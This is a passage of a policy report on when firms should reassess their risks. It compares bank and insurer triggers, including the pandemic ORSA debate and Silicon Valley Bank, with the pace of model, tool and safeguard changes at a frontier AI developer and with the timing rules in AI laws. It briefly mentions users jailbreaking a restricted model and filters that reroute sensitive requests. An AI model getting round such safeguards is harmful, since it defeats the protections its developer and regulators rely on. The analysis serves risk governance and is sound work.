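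Suppose by October some of Calder's new borrowers have stopped paying, and Calder writes off 300 million. Its capital ratio falls to about 11.9 per cent. If its euro-area requirements and guidance total 12 per cent, the EBA's trigger applies, and Calder should notify the ECB and prepare a revised capital plan. Calder can't avoid this by arguing that the loss was insignificant, because the trigger depends only on the level of capital.

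### The measurements beneath the yearly assessment

A bank can rely fairly safely on a yearly assessment because it updates other figures in between. Trading desks measure their market risk daily. EU banks report their capital ratios every quarter and their liquidity coverage ratio every month. The liquidity coverage ratio compares the cash and easily sold assets a bank holds with the outflows it might face in a 30-day crisis. Each business line also has risk limits. The ECB wants banks to report breaches of these limits up the management chain, and to act if their capital falls below their own internal thresholds.

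Investment firms have a similar arrangement. In its *IFPR implementation observations*, the FCA says they must hold enough resources to meet their requirements at all times, and it describes intervention points at which it expects a firm to act. A firm uses the yearly review to estimate how much it needs, and more frequent measurements to check whether it still has that much.

These measurements work well for Calder because its risks can all be measured in the same unit. The ratio changed when Calder bought the loans, before anyone had judged whether the purchase was significant. Because supervisors set the thresholds in advance, Calder can see how far it is from each one and act before reaching it.

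A bank's capital ratio can be misleading even if the bank calculates it often. The ratio can leave out losses on bonds recorded at their old price, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank before the bank failed in 2023. Risk weights can also be wrong if the rules or Calder's models understate how often property borrowers default, and calculating the ratio every day won't correct them. Frequent measurement tracks the size of risks the bank has already identified. The bank can use the yearly assessment to check whether it has missed any risks or measured them badly.

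### When the risk has no price

The ECB does not let banks leave out a risk just because it is hard to quantify. They should choose a conservative figure, using expert judgement where data are missing. For example, Calder might decide in January that a serious cyberattack could cost it 200 million. If it moves its payment system to a less secure supplier in May, its June figure will still be 200 million unless someone reconsiders it. Although the figure is in money, it does not update automatically the way the capital ratio did after the loan purchase.

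A firm that cannot express its main risks in money has further gaps. It can count incidents, test its controls and record how often they fail, perhaps daily. It can also set a limit for each measure, such as no more than two serious failures in a month, but it has no total to show when several measures, each within its limit, add up to too much risk. It may also lack a buffer that visibly shrinks before serious harm occurs, because a control can pass every test until someone finds a way round it.

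For risks of this kind, a trigger works better if it depends on a decision the firm is about to make than on a figure that may not change in time. The ECB asks banks to assess outsourcing before it begins, and the FCA asks firms to analyse a new product while preparing to launch it. In both cases, the figures won't change until the supplier has started work or the product is on sale. Most of a frontier AI developer's severe risks are of this kind, so its last full assessment is supported by less frequent measurement than a bank's, and the age of that assessment matters more.

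## Do significant-change triggers fire when they should?

A significant-change trigger works only if somebody recognises the change in time and acts on it. When the pandemic struck in 2020, supervisors in Belgium, the United States and Australia ordered new assessments or ran stress tests themselves rather than leaving this to firms. Before Silicon Valley Bank, a US lender, failed in March 2023, its own measures showed a problem, and its managers responded by changing the assumptions behind those measures.

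### How a firm decides that a change is significant

The rules for insurers don't define a significant change, so an insurer needs a benchmark for judging whether a change is significant. BaFin, Germany's financial supervisor, expects insurers to use the results of earlier stress tests (*How insurers can get stress tests right*, 2020). Suppose Northgate Mutual's last assessment found that a 30 per cent fall in share prices would reduce its capital from 180 to 140 per cent of its requirement. If shares then fall by 25 per cent in a week, Northgate can use that result to estimate the effect on its capital the same day and decide whether it needs a new assessment.

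This works only if the earlier tests were severe enough. BaFin spot-checked insurers' ORSA reports and found numerous stress tests that had no material effect on the measures the insurer was testing. Many insurers did not evaluate their results, or wrote only that the impact was not material. In a review described in its *Insurance Newsletter* (2021), the Central Bank of Ireland found that some insurers' reverse stress tests, which should start from the insurer's failure, didn't even threaten their capital requirements. An insurer that has run only tests like these doesn't know how large a change would have to be to matter.

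Comparing past projections with actual results can also reveal a change, because a growing gap suggests that the assessment no longer describes the company. The Central Bank of Ireland found that few insurers made this comparison. When it did so itself for a sample, it found that insurers had mostly erred on the side of caution, projecting higher capital requirements and lower funds than they later had. That is reassuring about those insurers' capital, but an insurer that never checks its projections would also miss errors in the other direction.

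The people in a firm who notice a change often don't decide whether it is significant. A claims manager may see an unusual pattern in March, the risk officer may hear about it in May, and the board may discuss it in July. The 30-day deadline for large US banks and the two-week deadline for European insurers don't limit this delay, because they aren't counted from the change itself. Counting from the change would be hard, because a gradual loosening of underwriting standards, unlike an acquisition, has no specific date.

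### Open wording and numerical tripwires

Open wording, such as "a significant change in the risk profile", covers events that nobody listed in advance. But it also lets a firm deny that a change is significant, or put off deciding, without clearly breaking the rule. The firm may be acting in good faith, because there are good reasons to wait for better information in the first weeks of a crisis, and usually still are a few weeks later.

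A numerical threshold, such as the capital level below which Calder should notify the ECB, removes most of this discretion. But it only catches changes in the quantity it tracks, and someone has to choose that quantity and the level before knowing what will go wrong.

A trigger can also miss a series of small changes. Suppose Northgate must reassess itself after any purchase that adds more than 10 per cent to its premium, and over two years it buys four small insurers that each add 8 per cent. Its premium has grown by 36 per cent, but no single purchase has required a reassessment. The rule would work better if it compared Northgate's premium with the figure in its last assessment. The second purchase would then trigger a new assessment, because the premium would have grown by almost 17 per cent.

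A firm can also deliberately stay just below the notification threshold. This may be harmless, or even what the supervisor wants. For example, a bank might have to notify its supervisor when a rise in interest rates would cost it more than £300 million. If it sells bonds to keep the potential loss at £290 million, the rule has limited its risk. If it instead lowers its estimate from £320 million to £290 million by changing a modelling assumption, its risk is the same as before, but it no longer has to notify the supervisor.

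Lowering the threshold would catch more changes but also cause more false alarms. A firm that has to reassess itself six times a year will probably produce routine documents, which its board will have less reason to read closely. Combining numerical and open-worded triggers helps, because a numerical threshold applies even when the firm would rather ignore a change, and open wording covers changes that no metric tracks. EIOPA's guidelines on governance partly do this by requiring insurers, as BaFin notes, to define in advance the situations that would warrant an ad hoc stress test.

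### EIOPA's statement on the pandemic

The pandemic should have been an easy case for open wording, because every insurer in Europe knew about it. Even so, EIOPA (2020) saw a need to consult on common expectations for the ORSA, and opened the consultation on 23 December 2020. The resulting *Supervisory Statement on ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (EIOPA, 2021) is dated 16 June 2021, some 15 months after the shock.

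EIOPA gives three examples of what can cause a material change in an insurer's risk profile:

- material changes in its exposure to market or credit risk, including possible downgrades and defaults;
- material changes in underwriting results in lines of business that the pandemic affected more;
- major changes to its business model, products, plans or strategy.

The first two examples are partly circular, since they explain a material change as a material change in something narrower. An insurer can still use them to decide where to look. Market losses appear within days, but underwriting results take longer, particularly if insurers and customers are in court over whether a policy covers a closed restaurant. A change of strategy is the only one of the three that an insurer can assess before it happens.

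EIOPA says insurers should judge "on an on-going basis" whether they need an ad hoc ORSA, and may discuss this with their supervisor while they decide. This clarification is useful because an insurer could reasonably have decided in April 2020 that the pandemic's effects were small and reached a different view in October. However, EIOPA did not say how often insurers should repeat the judgement, nor did it ask them to record a decision not to do a new assessment. Without such a record, a supervisor can't easily tell whether an insurer decided against a new assessment or never considered one.

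The draft was firmer than the final statement. The Actuarial Association of Europe's (2021) response form for the *Consultation paper on the Supervisory Statement on ORSA* reproduces the draft text. EIOPA believed that the pandemic should trigger an ad hoc ORSA if it materially affected an insurer's risk profile, especially if the regular ORSA had not taken it into account. Insurers were to send the result to their supervisor before the regular report if necessary. The final statement omits both sentences. Insurers still had a legal duty to reassess after a significant change, but EIOPA no longer told them that the pandemic should lead them to do so.

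### The objections and what EIOPA changed

Insurance Europe, the federation of national insurance associations, argued in *No need for separate COVID-19 supervisory statement for the ORSA* (2021) that Solvency II already contained most of the proposed requirements. It also feared that common guidance would make insurers focus on satisfying EIOPA and neglect risks specific to their own business. The federation has an interest in less guidance, but the concern is plausible. If every insurer in a country runs the same pandemic scenario, an insurer whose main problem is that it relies heavily on one reinsurer may spend less time on that problem.

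Insurance Europe also said that the pandemic affected risks insurers already had, such as a fall in share prices, and was not itself a new risk. EIOPA largely accepted this. It had called the pandemic a new risk in its draft, but in the final statement it asked insurers to assess the pandemic's effect on existing risks and identify any additional ones. The distinction matters for a trigger because a firm that looks only for new kinds of risk may overlook a large change in a familiar one.

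The sharpest disagreement was over EIOPA's draft proposal that insurers plan remedies if their solvency ratio came under pressure or fell below limits they had set themselves. Insurance Europe replied that such limits had no basis in Solvency II and that the only proper reference point was the capital requirement. EIOPA changed the wording but still asked insurers to plan before a breach. In the final version, an insurer should plan remedies if its scenarios show that it may breach the requirement within three months, that its ratio may come under pressure, or that the ratio may fall below the insurer's own target. EIOPA had the better argument, because an insurer that waits until it has breached the requirement to look for remedies will find fewer available, and new capital is expensive in a crisis.

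The Actuarial Association of Europe expected the statement to have no impact on insurers, because they already had to perform an ad hoc ORSA after a material change and the pandemic would be such a change for many of them. It wanted EIOPA to clarify how an insurer should judge whether its regular ORSA had failed to anticipate the pandemic's effects, for example by checking whether it had included a pandemic scenario or by comparing its projections with the outcome. EIOPA removed the passage that had prompted the question and didn't answer it in the final statement.

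The actuaries also said it was hard to assess a crisis while it was happening. A stress test normally adds a shock to ordinary conditions. In March 2020 the extra interest that companies paid on their bonds was already very high, so adding a standard shock could produce an unrealistic scenario. The actuaries asked for guidance on setting shocks in these conditions. EIOPA told insurers to use several scenarios of different severity and to document the uncertainty, but gave no method for choosing the numbers.

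### Is a partial assessment enough?

EIOPA says that an insurer that decides to carry out an ad hoc ORSA should consider whether it needs a full one or can concentrate on particular risks and their effects, for example on whether it still meets its capital requirement. The Actuarial Association of Europe welcomed this, although it thought existing rules already allowed partial assessments. These are quicker and cheaper, so insurers have less reason to put them off.

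The actuaries' association identified two drawbacks. The board may be unable to direct an ad hoc assessment as it directs a scheduled one, because the work has to begin before the board can discuss its design. A short update may also leave out some of the measures that EIOPA wanted insurers to reconsider, such as their overall risk limits. The association also saw a tension between this flexibility and EIOPA's expectation that most insurers would look at least three years ahead.

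A partial assessment is probably enough when a change affects only one part of the business. If Northgate loses one of its reinsurers, it can work out what that does to its storm cover without reconsidering its pension scheme. But the Central Bank of Ireland observed that an event like the pandemic could reduce the value of an insurer's assets, increase its liabilities and change the amount of business it wrote, all at once. It also found that many insurers tested risks separately and paid too little attention to the links between them, and BaFin reported much the same in Germany. An insurer that does this could easily reassess only its investments and miss what falling premiums would do to the same balance sheet. Before limiting an assessment, an insurer should at least check briefly that the change is not affecting the rest of the business.

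### How many insurers reassessed themselves?

There is little public evidence. In its *COVID-19 ORSA guide*, the consultancy Milliman expected that many companies planning to present their ORSA to the board late in 2020 would have to do an early one. This was a forecast, and Milliman sells help with such work. By August 2020 BaFin had looked at some ad hoc ORSAs. The University of Münster's list of pandemic notices (2020) includes BaFin's analysis of 5 August, whose title says companies' practice had room for improvement. Later that month BaFin said it would monitor whether the pandemic led to more ad hoc reports.

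EIOPA published its statement on 19 July 2021. In the accompanying news item, *Supervisory statement on the ORSA in the context of COVID-19* (2021), it expected that most insurers had captured the pandemic in their ORSA "by now". This expectation is not a count, and it is little evidence that the trigger worked. By July 2021, every insurer on a yearly cycle should have completed at least one regular assessment since the pandemic began, and could have covered the pandemic there without the trigger firing.

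A low number of ad hoc ORSAs would not prove that the trigger had failed. An insurer whose regular ORSA was due in May 2020 could cover the pandemic in that assessment, and some insurers may have had no significant change to assess. To judge the trigger, a supervisor would have to identify the insurers whose risks changed materially soon after their last assessment and find out how long each took to begin another. EIOPA's statement and the Irish review contain no such figures.

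The trigger's wording seems to have left people unsure. In survey results published in November 2021, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2021) wrote only that the pandemic "could qualify for an ad-hoc ORSA". If the wording is unclear about an event that closed much of the economy, it is unlikely to be clear about a new product or a weakness in a model.

### When the supervisor pulls the trigger

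During the pandemic, some supervisors didn't wait for insurers to decide whether to reassess their risks. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe, Belgium's supervisor asked every insurer to carry out a specific ORSA before the end of 2020, covering its solvency, liquidity and ability to keep operating. France's supervisor gave insurers more time to submit their regular report so they could include the effects of the pandemic. This spared insurers a second assessment but meant the supervisor received the regular one later.

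The Central Bank of Ireland told insurers to check whether circumstances had made the scenarios in their previous ORSAs inadequate, as the law firm William Fry reported in *Central Bank Publishes Insurance Newsletter*. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority's *Stress testing insurers during COVID-19* describes several stress tests the regulator ran in 2020 with the 21 largest life insurers, which wrote 90 per cent of the sector's premiums, and with four mortgage insurers.

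The largest exercise of this kind was in US banking. Large banks had based the yearly capital plans due in early April 2020 on scenarios that the Federal Reserve published in February, in which unemployment peaked at 10 per cent. Actual unemployment reached 14.7 per cent in April. In June the Federal Reserve ordered all large banks to submit new plans, suspended share buybacks and capped dividends. It published two new scenarios in September and gave the banks until early November to respond.

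The December results covered 33 banks. Under the new scenarios, the banks would together have lost more than $600 billion. In the more severe scenario, their average capital ratio would have fallen from 12.2 to 9.6 per cent, well above the 4.5 per cent minimum. The Federal Reserve then allowed limited buybacks to resume.

| Date | Event | Time since the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020 |
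|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2020 | The Federal Reserve orders new capital plans | 3½ months |
| 2 November 2020 | US banks' new plans are due | Nearly 8 months |
| 18 December 2020 | The Federal Reserve publishes the results | 9 months |
| 31 December 2020 | Belgian insurers' deadline for a specific ORSA | Nearly 10 months |
| 16 June 2021 | Date of EIOPA's statement | 15 months |

An order to every bank means that no bank reveals a weakness by being the first to declare a material change, none can deny that it is affected, and the supervisor can compare the results because all the banks use the same scenarios. But this order came more than three months after the shock, and the results arrived when the next yearly cycle was about to begin. In the meantime, the restrictions on dividends and buybacks, which the Federal Reserve imposed without waiting for the new plans, did more to protect the banks'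 capital.

This episode does not show whether the banks' own trigger would have worked. The Federal Reserve ordered new plans from all of them, so it is impossible to tell which banks would have acted without the order. Such orders suit industry-wide shocks but are less likely to catch a change at a single bank.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and invested much of the money in long-term bonds. According to the Federal Reserve's review of April 2023, its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to more than $211 billion at the end of 2021. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. On 9 March 2023, the day after the bank announced that it had sold bonds at a loss, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning.

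The rules for large banks were slow to take effect for Silicon Valley Bank. Stricter standards apply to companies with $100 billion in assets, but the Federal Reserve uses a four-quarter average, so a fast-growing company is well above that threshold before it counts as having crossed it. The bank's parent crossed it in 2021. The parent then had a transition period before the supervisory stress test applied, and companies in its category took the test only in even-numbered years. Its first test would have been in 2024, a year after the bank failed. A different supervisory team also took over in February 2021 and issued its first full set of ratings in August 2022.

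Timing was therefore part of the problem, because the threshold measured only the company's size. Its assets had already grown by more than 60 per cent during 2020, and a trigger based on growth since the last full assessment could have prompted a closer examination a year or more earlier.

But an earlier stress test might well have missed the danger. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with very low interest rates, whereas Silicon Valley Bank lost money because rates rose. If the company had taken the test in 2022, it could have passed and used the result to reassure its customers.

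The bank also had a trigger that worked. It set limits on how much a change in interest rates could reduce its economic value, and the Federal Reserve found that the bank had breached them on and off since 2017. In April 2022 the bank's managers responded to a breach by assuming that customers would leave their deposits in the bank for longer. Deposits that stay for years offset the risk of long-term bonds, so the new assumption reduced the measured risk without the bank selling any bonds. The bank also repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive a run on deposits, and again changed assumptions instead of fully addressing the risk.

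The bank's supervisors had 31 open findings against it when it failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks, and had criticised how it modelled interest-rate risk in November 2022. The Federal Reserve concluded that they had been too slow to make the bank fix the problems they found. It thought stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

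On this evidence, late timing made the failure more likely, but the larger faults were that the managers were unwilling to act on their own measurements and the supervisors were slow to force them to. A new assessment in the summer of 2022 would have helped only if someone independent of the managers had checked the assumption about deposits.

The Federal Reserve could also have ordered new capital plans from all large banks in 2022, as it had in 2020, but it did not, even though the rise in interest rates was public and affected every bank. A supervisor's trigger also depends on judgement, and a gradual rise in rates, even a steep one, is easier to treat as ordinary than a pandemic.

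All three cases became public because of a crisis, so they can't show how often triggers work in ordinary years. An insurer that reassesses itself before an acquisition, dislikes the result and abandons the deal will seldom appear in a supervisor's review.

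## How much changes at a frontier AI developer within a year?

The frontier developer Anthropic released at least 12 more models in the year after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. It also changed the tools, users and safeguards around models already on sale. Most of the new models were small upgrades or cheaper versions, so a count of releases overstates the number of large gains in capability, probably by a factor of two to three and a half.

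### One developer's releases

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, followed by Sonnet and Opus, and in June 2026 the company added Fable at the top. The table covers models on general release, starting with Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, 2025). The scores come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and use data from 1 September 2026, so the newest models have no scores.

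| Model | Release date | Days since the previous dated release | Epoch index score (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 12 | 152.2 (149.9–154.3) |
| Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 58 | 155.9 (154.1–157.7) |
| Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 157.7 (155.6–159.8) |
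| Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 12 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 21 | 155.9 (153.2–157.9) |
| Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 24 | 161.6 (158.9–164.7) |
| Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 39 | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 21 | – |
| Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | – | – |
| Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | – | – |
| Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 48 | – |

The last two rows are based on CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*, which dates Haiku 5.5 to October, and Anthropic's *Announcements*, which gives the date of Fable 5.2.

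The top two tiers, Opus and Fable, matter most for severe risks. Anthropic released eight models in these tiers in the 350 days after Opus 4.5, about one every six weeks. There are too few releases to establish whether the pace is changing. The gaps between Fable 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 shrank from 45 to 39 to 21 days, but the next release in these tiers came 48 days later.

Other developers release models at a similar pace. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Seventeen models then took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

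Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader. If it counted only statistically significant differences, several of the leads would last moderately longer. The ranking can also change afterwards. In the data behind this count, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0, but in the September data Fable 5 led by 162.5 to 161.7, although neither company had changed its model.

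### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch builds its index from more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. It estimates one general ability level for each model and a difficulty level for each benchmark, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. This allows comparisons between models that were given different tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The points are meaningful only in such comparisons, and no particular score marks the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

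The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI divided the data at April 2024 instead and found a similar increase, from about 8 points a year to about 15.

Anthropic's best score rose faster, from 150.0 to 162.5 in the 197 days between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5, while Epoch's trend line for the whole industry rose by less than 8 points. Opus 4.5 was behind the leading models, and Fable 5 caught up with them. Someone who used the industry's rate to estimate how much Anthropic's models had improved since its last assessment would have substantially underestimated the change.

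The index has several weaknesses. Epoch AI refits it whenever new results arrive, so a model's score can change without new tests of that model. The set of benchmarks also changes. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced 13 additions to the tests Epoch AI tracks, seven of which feed into the index. Developers may report only their flattering results, which Epoch offsets with its own tests and independent leaderboards. They can also optimise a model for well-known benchmarks, which is harder to correct.

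The uncertainty is large compared with a year's progress. The interval for Fable 5 is more than 6 points wide, which equals over five months of progress at the current rate. If the trend continued to early December 2026, the next leading model would score about 169, but Epoch's 90 per cent range is 165 to 175.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures capability in a more intuitive unit. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has an even chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR put the horizon of Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, which is how long a skilled person would need for the task, not how long the model works.

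Horizons have grown exponentially, so METR states the trend as a doubling time. The answer depends heavily on which years it includes:

| Data window or source | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| METR, models since 2019 | 6½ to 7 months | 3- to 4-fold |
| Several later estimates from 2026 | About 4 months | 8-fold |

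The spread is much wider than for Epoch's index, partly because progress sped up. Epoch AI reports that METR's horizon began growing 40 per cent faster in October 2024, so a window that reaches back to 2019 averages a slow period with a fast one. But a short window contains few models, so one unusually good or bad result can change the estimate a lot. A doubling time of about four months seems a reasonable central guess, with a wide margin on both sides.

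In March 2026 METR also corrected its method, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. The busiest part of Anthropic's year began soon afterwards. Since May, METR has been able to say that the strongest models are beyond the range it can measure well, but not how far beyond or how fast they are improving.

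A model is expected to fail half the time on tasks at its 50 per cent horizon. This is too unreliable for most business uses, so researchers also calculate an 80 per cent horizon, which is shorter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the doubling time of METR's 80 per cent horizon at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). At that rate, the tasks a model can finish 80 per cent of the time become about seven times longer in a year. On the institute's own cyber tasks, recent models were above the trend since 2024. Cyber ability, for which safety frameworks set thresholds, may therefore be growing faster than a general measure of software skill would suggest. An attacker may also need less reliability than a business, since someone who can try a hundred times may need to succeed only once.

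### Sudden gains within a steady trend

A developer's next model could be much more dangerous than its last even if progress keeps following Epoch's fairly straight line, because dangerous abilities often depend on getting many steps right.

Suppose an attack on a computer network has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. A model that makes an error on 20 per cent of the steps completes the attack about 1 per cent of the time. If each new model halves the error rate, the next three succeed in 12, 36 and 60 per cent of attempts. Steady improvement in the error rate therefore leads from a model that looks harmless to one that usually succeeds in only three new models. In a real attack, a model can notice an error and try again, which makes success easier and could make the jump happen sooner.

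Benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped path. Successive models score close to zero for several releases while a test is far too hard for them, then scores climb quickly once the problems are within their ability. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives an example. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent and Fable 5 scored 88 per cent. Fable 5's score comes from a revised version of the test, so the two may not be strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

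An index that averages over dozens of tests can also hide a jump in one of them. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and ten weeks later Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent. On a coding benchmark, the same upgrade raised the score only from 56.3 to 69.9 per cent. Anthropic said that the model had improved even at robot tasks it had not been explicitly trained on. Moving a robot arm isn't a severe risk in itself, but if a model's score on a skill can more than double without anyone training for it, a developer can't choose which dangers to test for based only on what it set out to improve.

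### Changes without a new model

A model report holds for particular tools, filters and users, all of which can change while the model stays the same.

Changes to tools are the easiest to follow, because companies advertise them. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 list 11 changes to its Claude products, and about half of them gave Claude access to something new. On 5 November, Anthropic began to let US subscribers link their bank, credit card and investment accounts. On 20 November, it began to offer Team and Enterprise customers computer use, which lets Claude see a user's screen and work in desktop apps. Four days later, it let Claude send files to connected apps. A model that operates a desktop can do damage without a person first acting on its mistake, as someone must when a model only writes text. Most of these changes are therefore directly relevant to the risk that a model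 takes harmful actions on somebody's systems, though they have nothing to do with biological weapons.

Changes come too fast for anyone to assess each one separately. Users of Claude's desktop app can now choose to receive a new version about once a day.

Users largely decide how long a model works without supervision. Epoch let models work alone for weeks at a time on MirrorCode, a benchmark it developed with METR in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch. An Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 write a prototype operating system, which it did by directing more than 1,000 subordinate agents around the clock for eight days. A safety test that lasts a few hours gives little evidence about how a model behaves on the sixth day of such a run, so a customer who allows longer runs can put a model in conditions its developer did not assess.

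Safeguards can also change separately from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic sells Fable to customers generally but offers Mythos, whose safeguards are designed to permit work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, only through trusted access programmes. Anthropic can adjust the safeguards and who has access to each product without training anything.

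According to The Decoder, when a filter in Fable 5 detected a sensitive question, for example about biology or hacking, the system passed the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic expected this in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured it in about 8 per cent of its tasks. Customers dislike needless blocks, so a developer has a commercial reason to loosen such a filter. In *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Goel reports Anthropic's claim that the filters in Fable 5.2 block fewer harmless requests and are as robust as before. More accurate filters could achieve both, but fewer blocks don't prove that the filters are more accurate, because a filter that misses more harmful requests also blocks less.

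Safeguards can weaken even if the developer doesn't change them, because users look for ways round them. In mid-2026 the US government restricted access to Mythos over concerns that people could jailbreak it (trick it into ignoring its safeguards) for malicious purposes. *GPT-5.6 arrives, but only for approved partners* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the controls after daily negotiations with Anthropic. Both decisions changed who could use the model, and so changed the risk.

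Internal deployment is the hardest kind of change to see from outside. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, discusses a November 2026 METR report on AI research at Anthropic. The report's main estimate concerned a model that Anthropic was using internally, not the newly released Mythos 5.2. METR had also tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one customers received. A table of releases includes neither the internal model nor the early version, although both could already have affected Anthropic's own work and systems.

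### How many of the changes matter?

Many releases add little to a developer's severe risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) describes a model that performs close to Opus 4.8 at a lower price and is much less able at cybersecurity tasks than the company's Opus models of the time. Customers could already use Opus 4.8, so Sonnet 5 gave would-be attackers little that was new. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, though Opus 5 scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1 would cost typical users 25 per cent less than Fable 5.

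Even the largest upgrades can make little difference to everyday work. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi judged Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, although he recommended it for long and difficult tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. High scores therefore don't necessarily indicate general competence. These findings are less reassuring about severe risks, because the models have improved most on difficult, specialised tasks.

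The scores in the table give a rough estimate of how much a release count overstates change. Epoch has scores for seven models that Anthropic released after Opus 4.5. Three of them, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, scored below a model the company already sold. The other four each set a new company record, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 did so by less than 2 points, well within the margin of error. Only Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 clearly improved on the previous record, by about 5 points each.

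The seven releases therefore include four new records and two clear advances, so counting releases overstates the number of improvements by a factor of 1.75 to 3.5. If the five later releases follow the same pattern, the 12 releases include about seven records and three or four clear advances. On this estimate, Anthropic's most capable model improved substantially every three or four months.

This crude calculation probably understates the risk. It leaves out jumps in a single skill and changes in tools, filters and users. It also compares each model only with the one before. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were small steps, but together they added almost 3 points to Opus 4.6, just as Northgate's four small purchases added up to a large one. A lower price can also increase risk, because large-scale misuse costs money. When Anthropic cut the price of Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens (the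 units of text that a model reads), the same budget bought 25 per cent more tokens.

AI may also be speeding up the research that produces the next models. In its system card for Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. Two months later, according to thezvi, METR estimated that AI was accelerating AI research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly up to 3 times. He concluded that the company could not confidently deny a large effect. The central estimate is just compatible with Anthropic's finding, which concerned an earlier model, but the top of METR's range is not. Even at 1.9 times, research that once took a year would take a little over six months. New models also need computing power and testing, which AI may not speed up as much, so releases would not necessarily come twice as often. But Anthropic would be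 unwise to assume, when planning its next year of assessments, that its models will change no faster than they did in 2026.

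## What timing do AI laws and codes require?

AI rules in the European Union and three US states tie deadlines mainly to events. A developer has to report on a new model by the time it releases it, however recently it reported on the last one. The rules differ more over changes to a model already released. Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must finish a new assessment before releasing a change that undermines the previous assessment. California and New York require a new report only if the developer has "substantially modified" the model, and they let each large developer define that term. Illinois closely follows California and New York but also requires a yearly audit.

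### The EU Code and its signatories

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms that could spread across the EU market or society. The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a schedule for this work. Every signatory must assess at least four risks: large cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, loss of control over a model, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

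Signing is voluntary. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory of only this chapter. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may also show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can now request information, seek access to a model or have one recalled. These powers are for enforcing the Act, not the Code, so meeting or missing the Code's deadlines does not by itself settle whether a signatory has complied with the law.

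### Reviews and tests under the Code

A signatory must approve its safety framework at least two weeks before it places a model on the market. It must review the framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework has become inadequate or that it is not following the framework properly. The European Commission's examples of such grounds include safeguards that are becoming less effective, a change in how the signatory develops models, and a serious incident or near miss involving its own model or a similar one from another company. The signatory must give the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, within five business days of any update.

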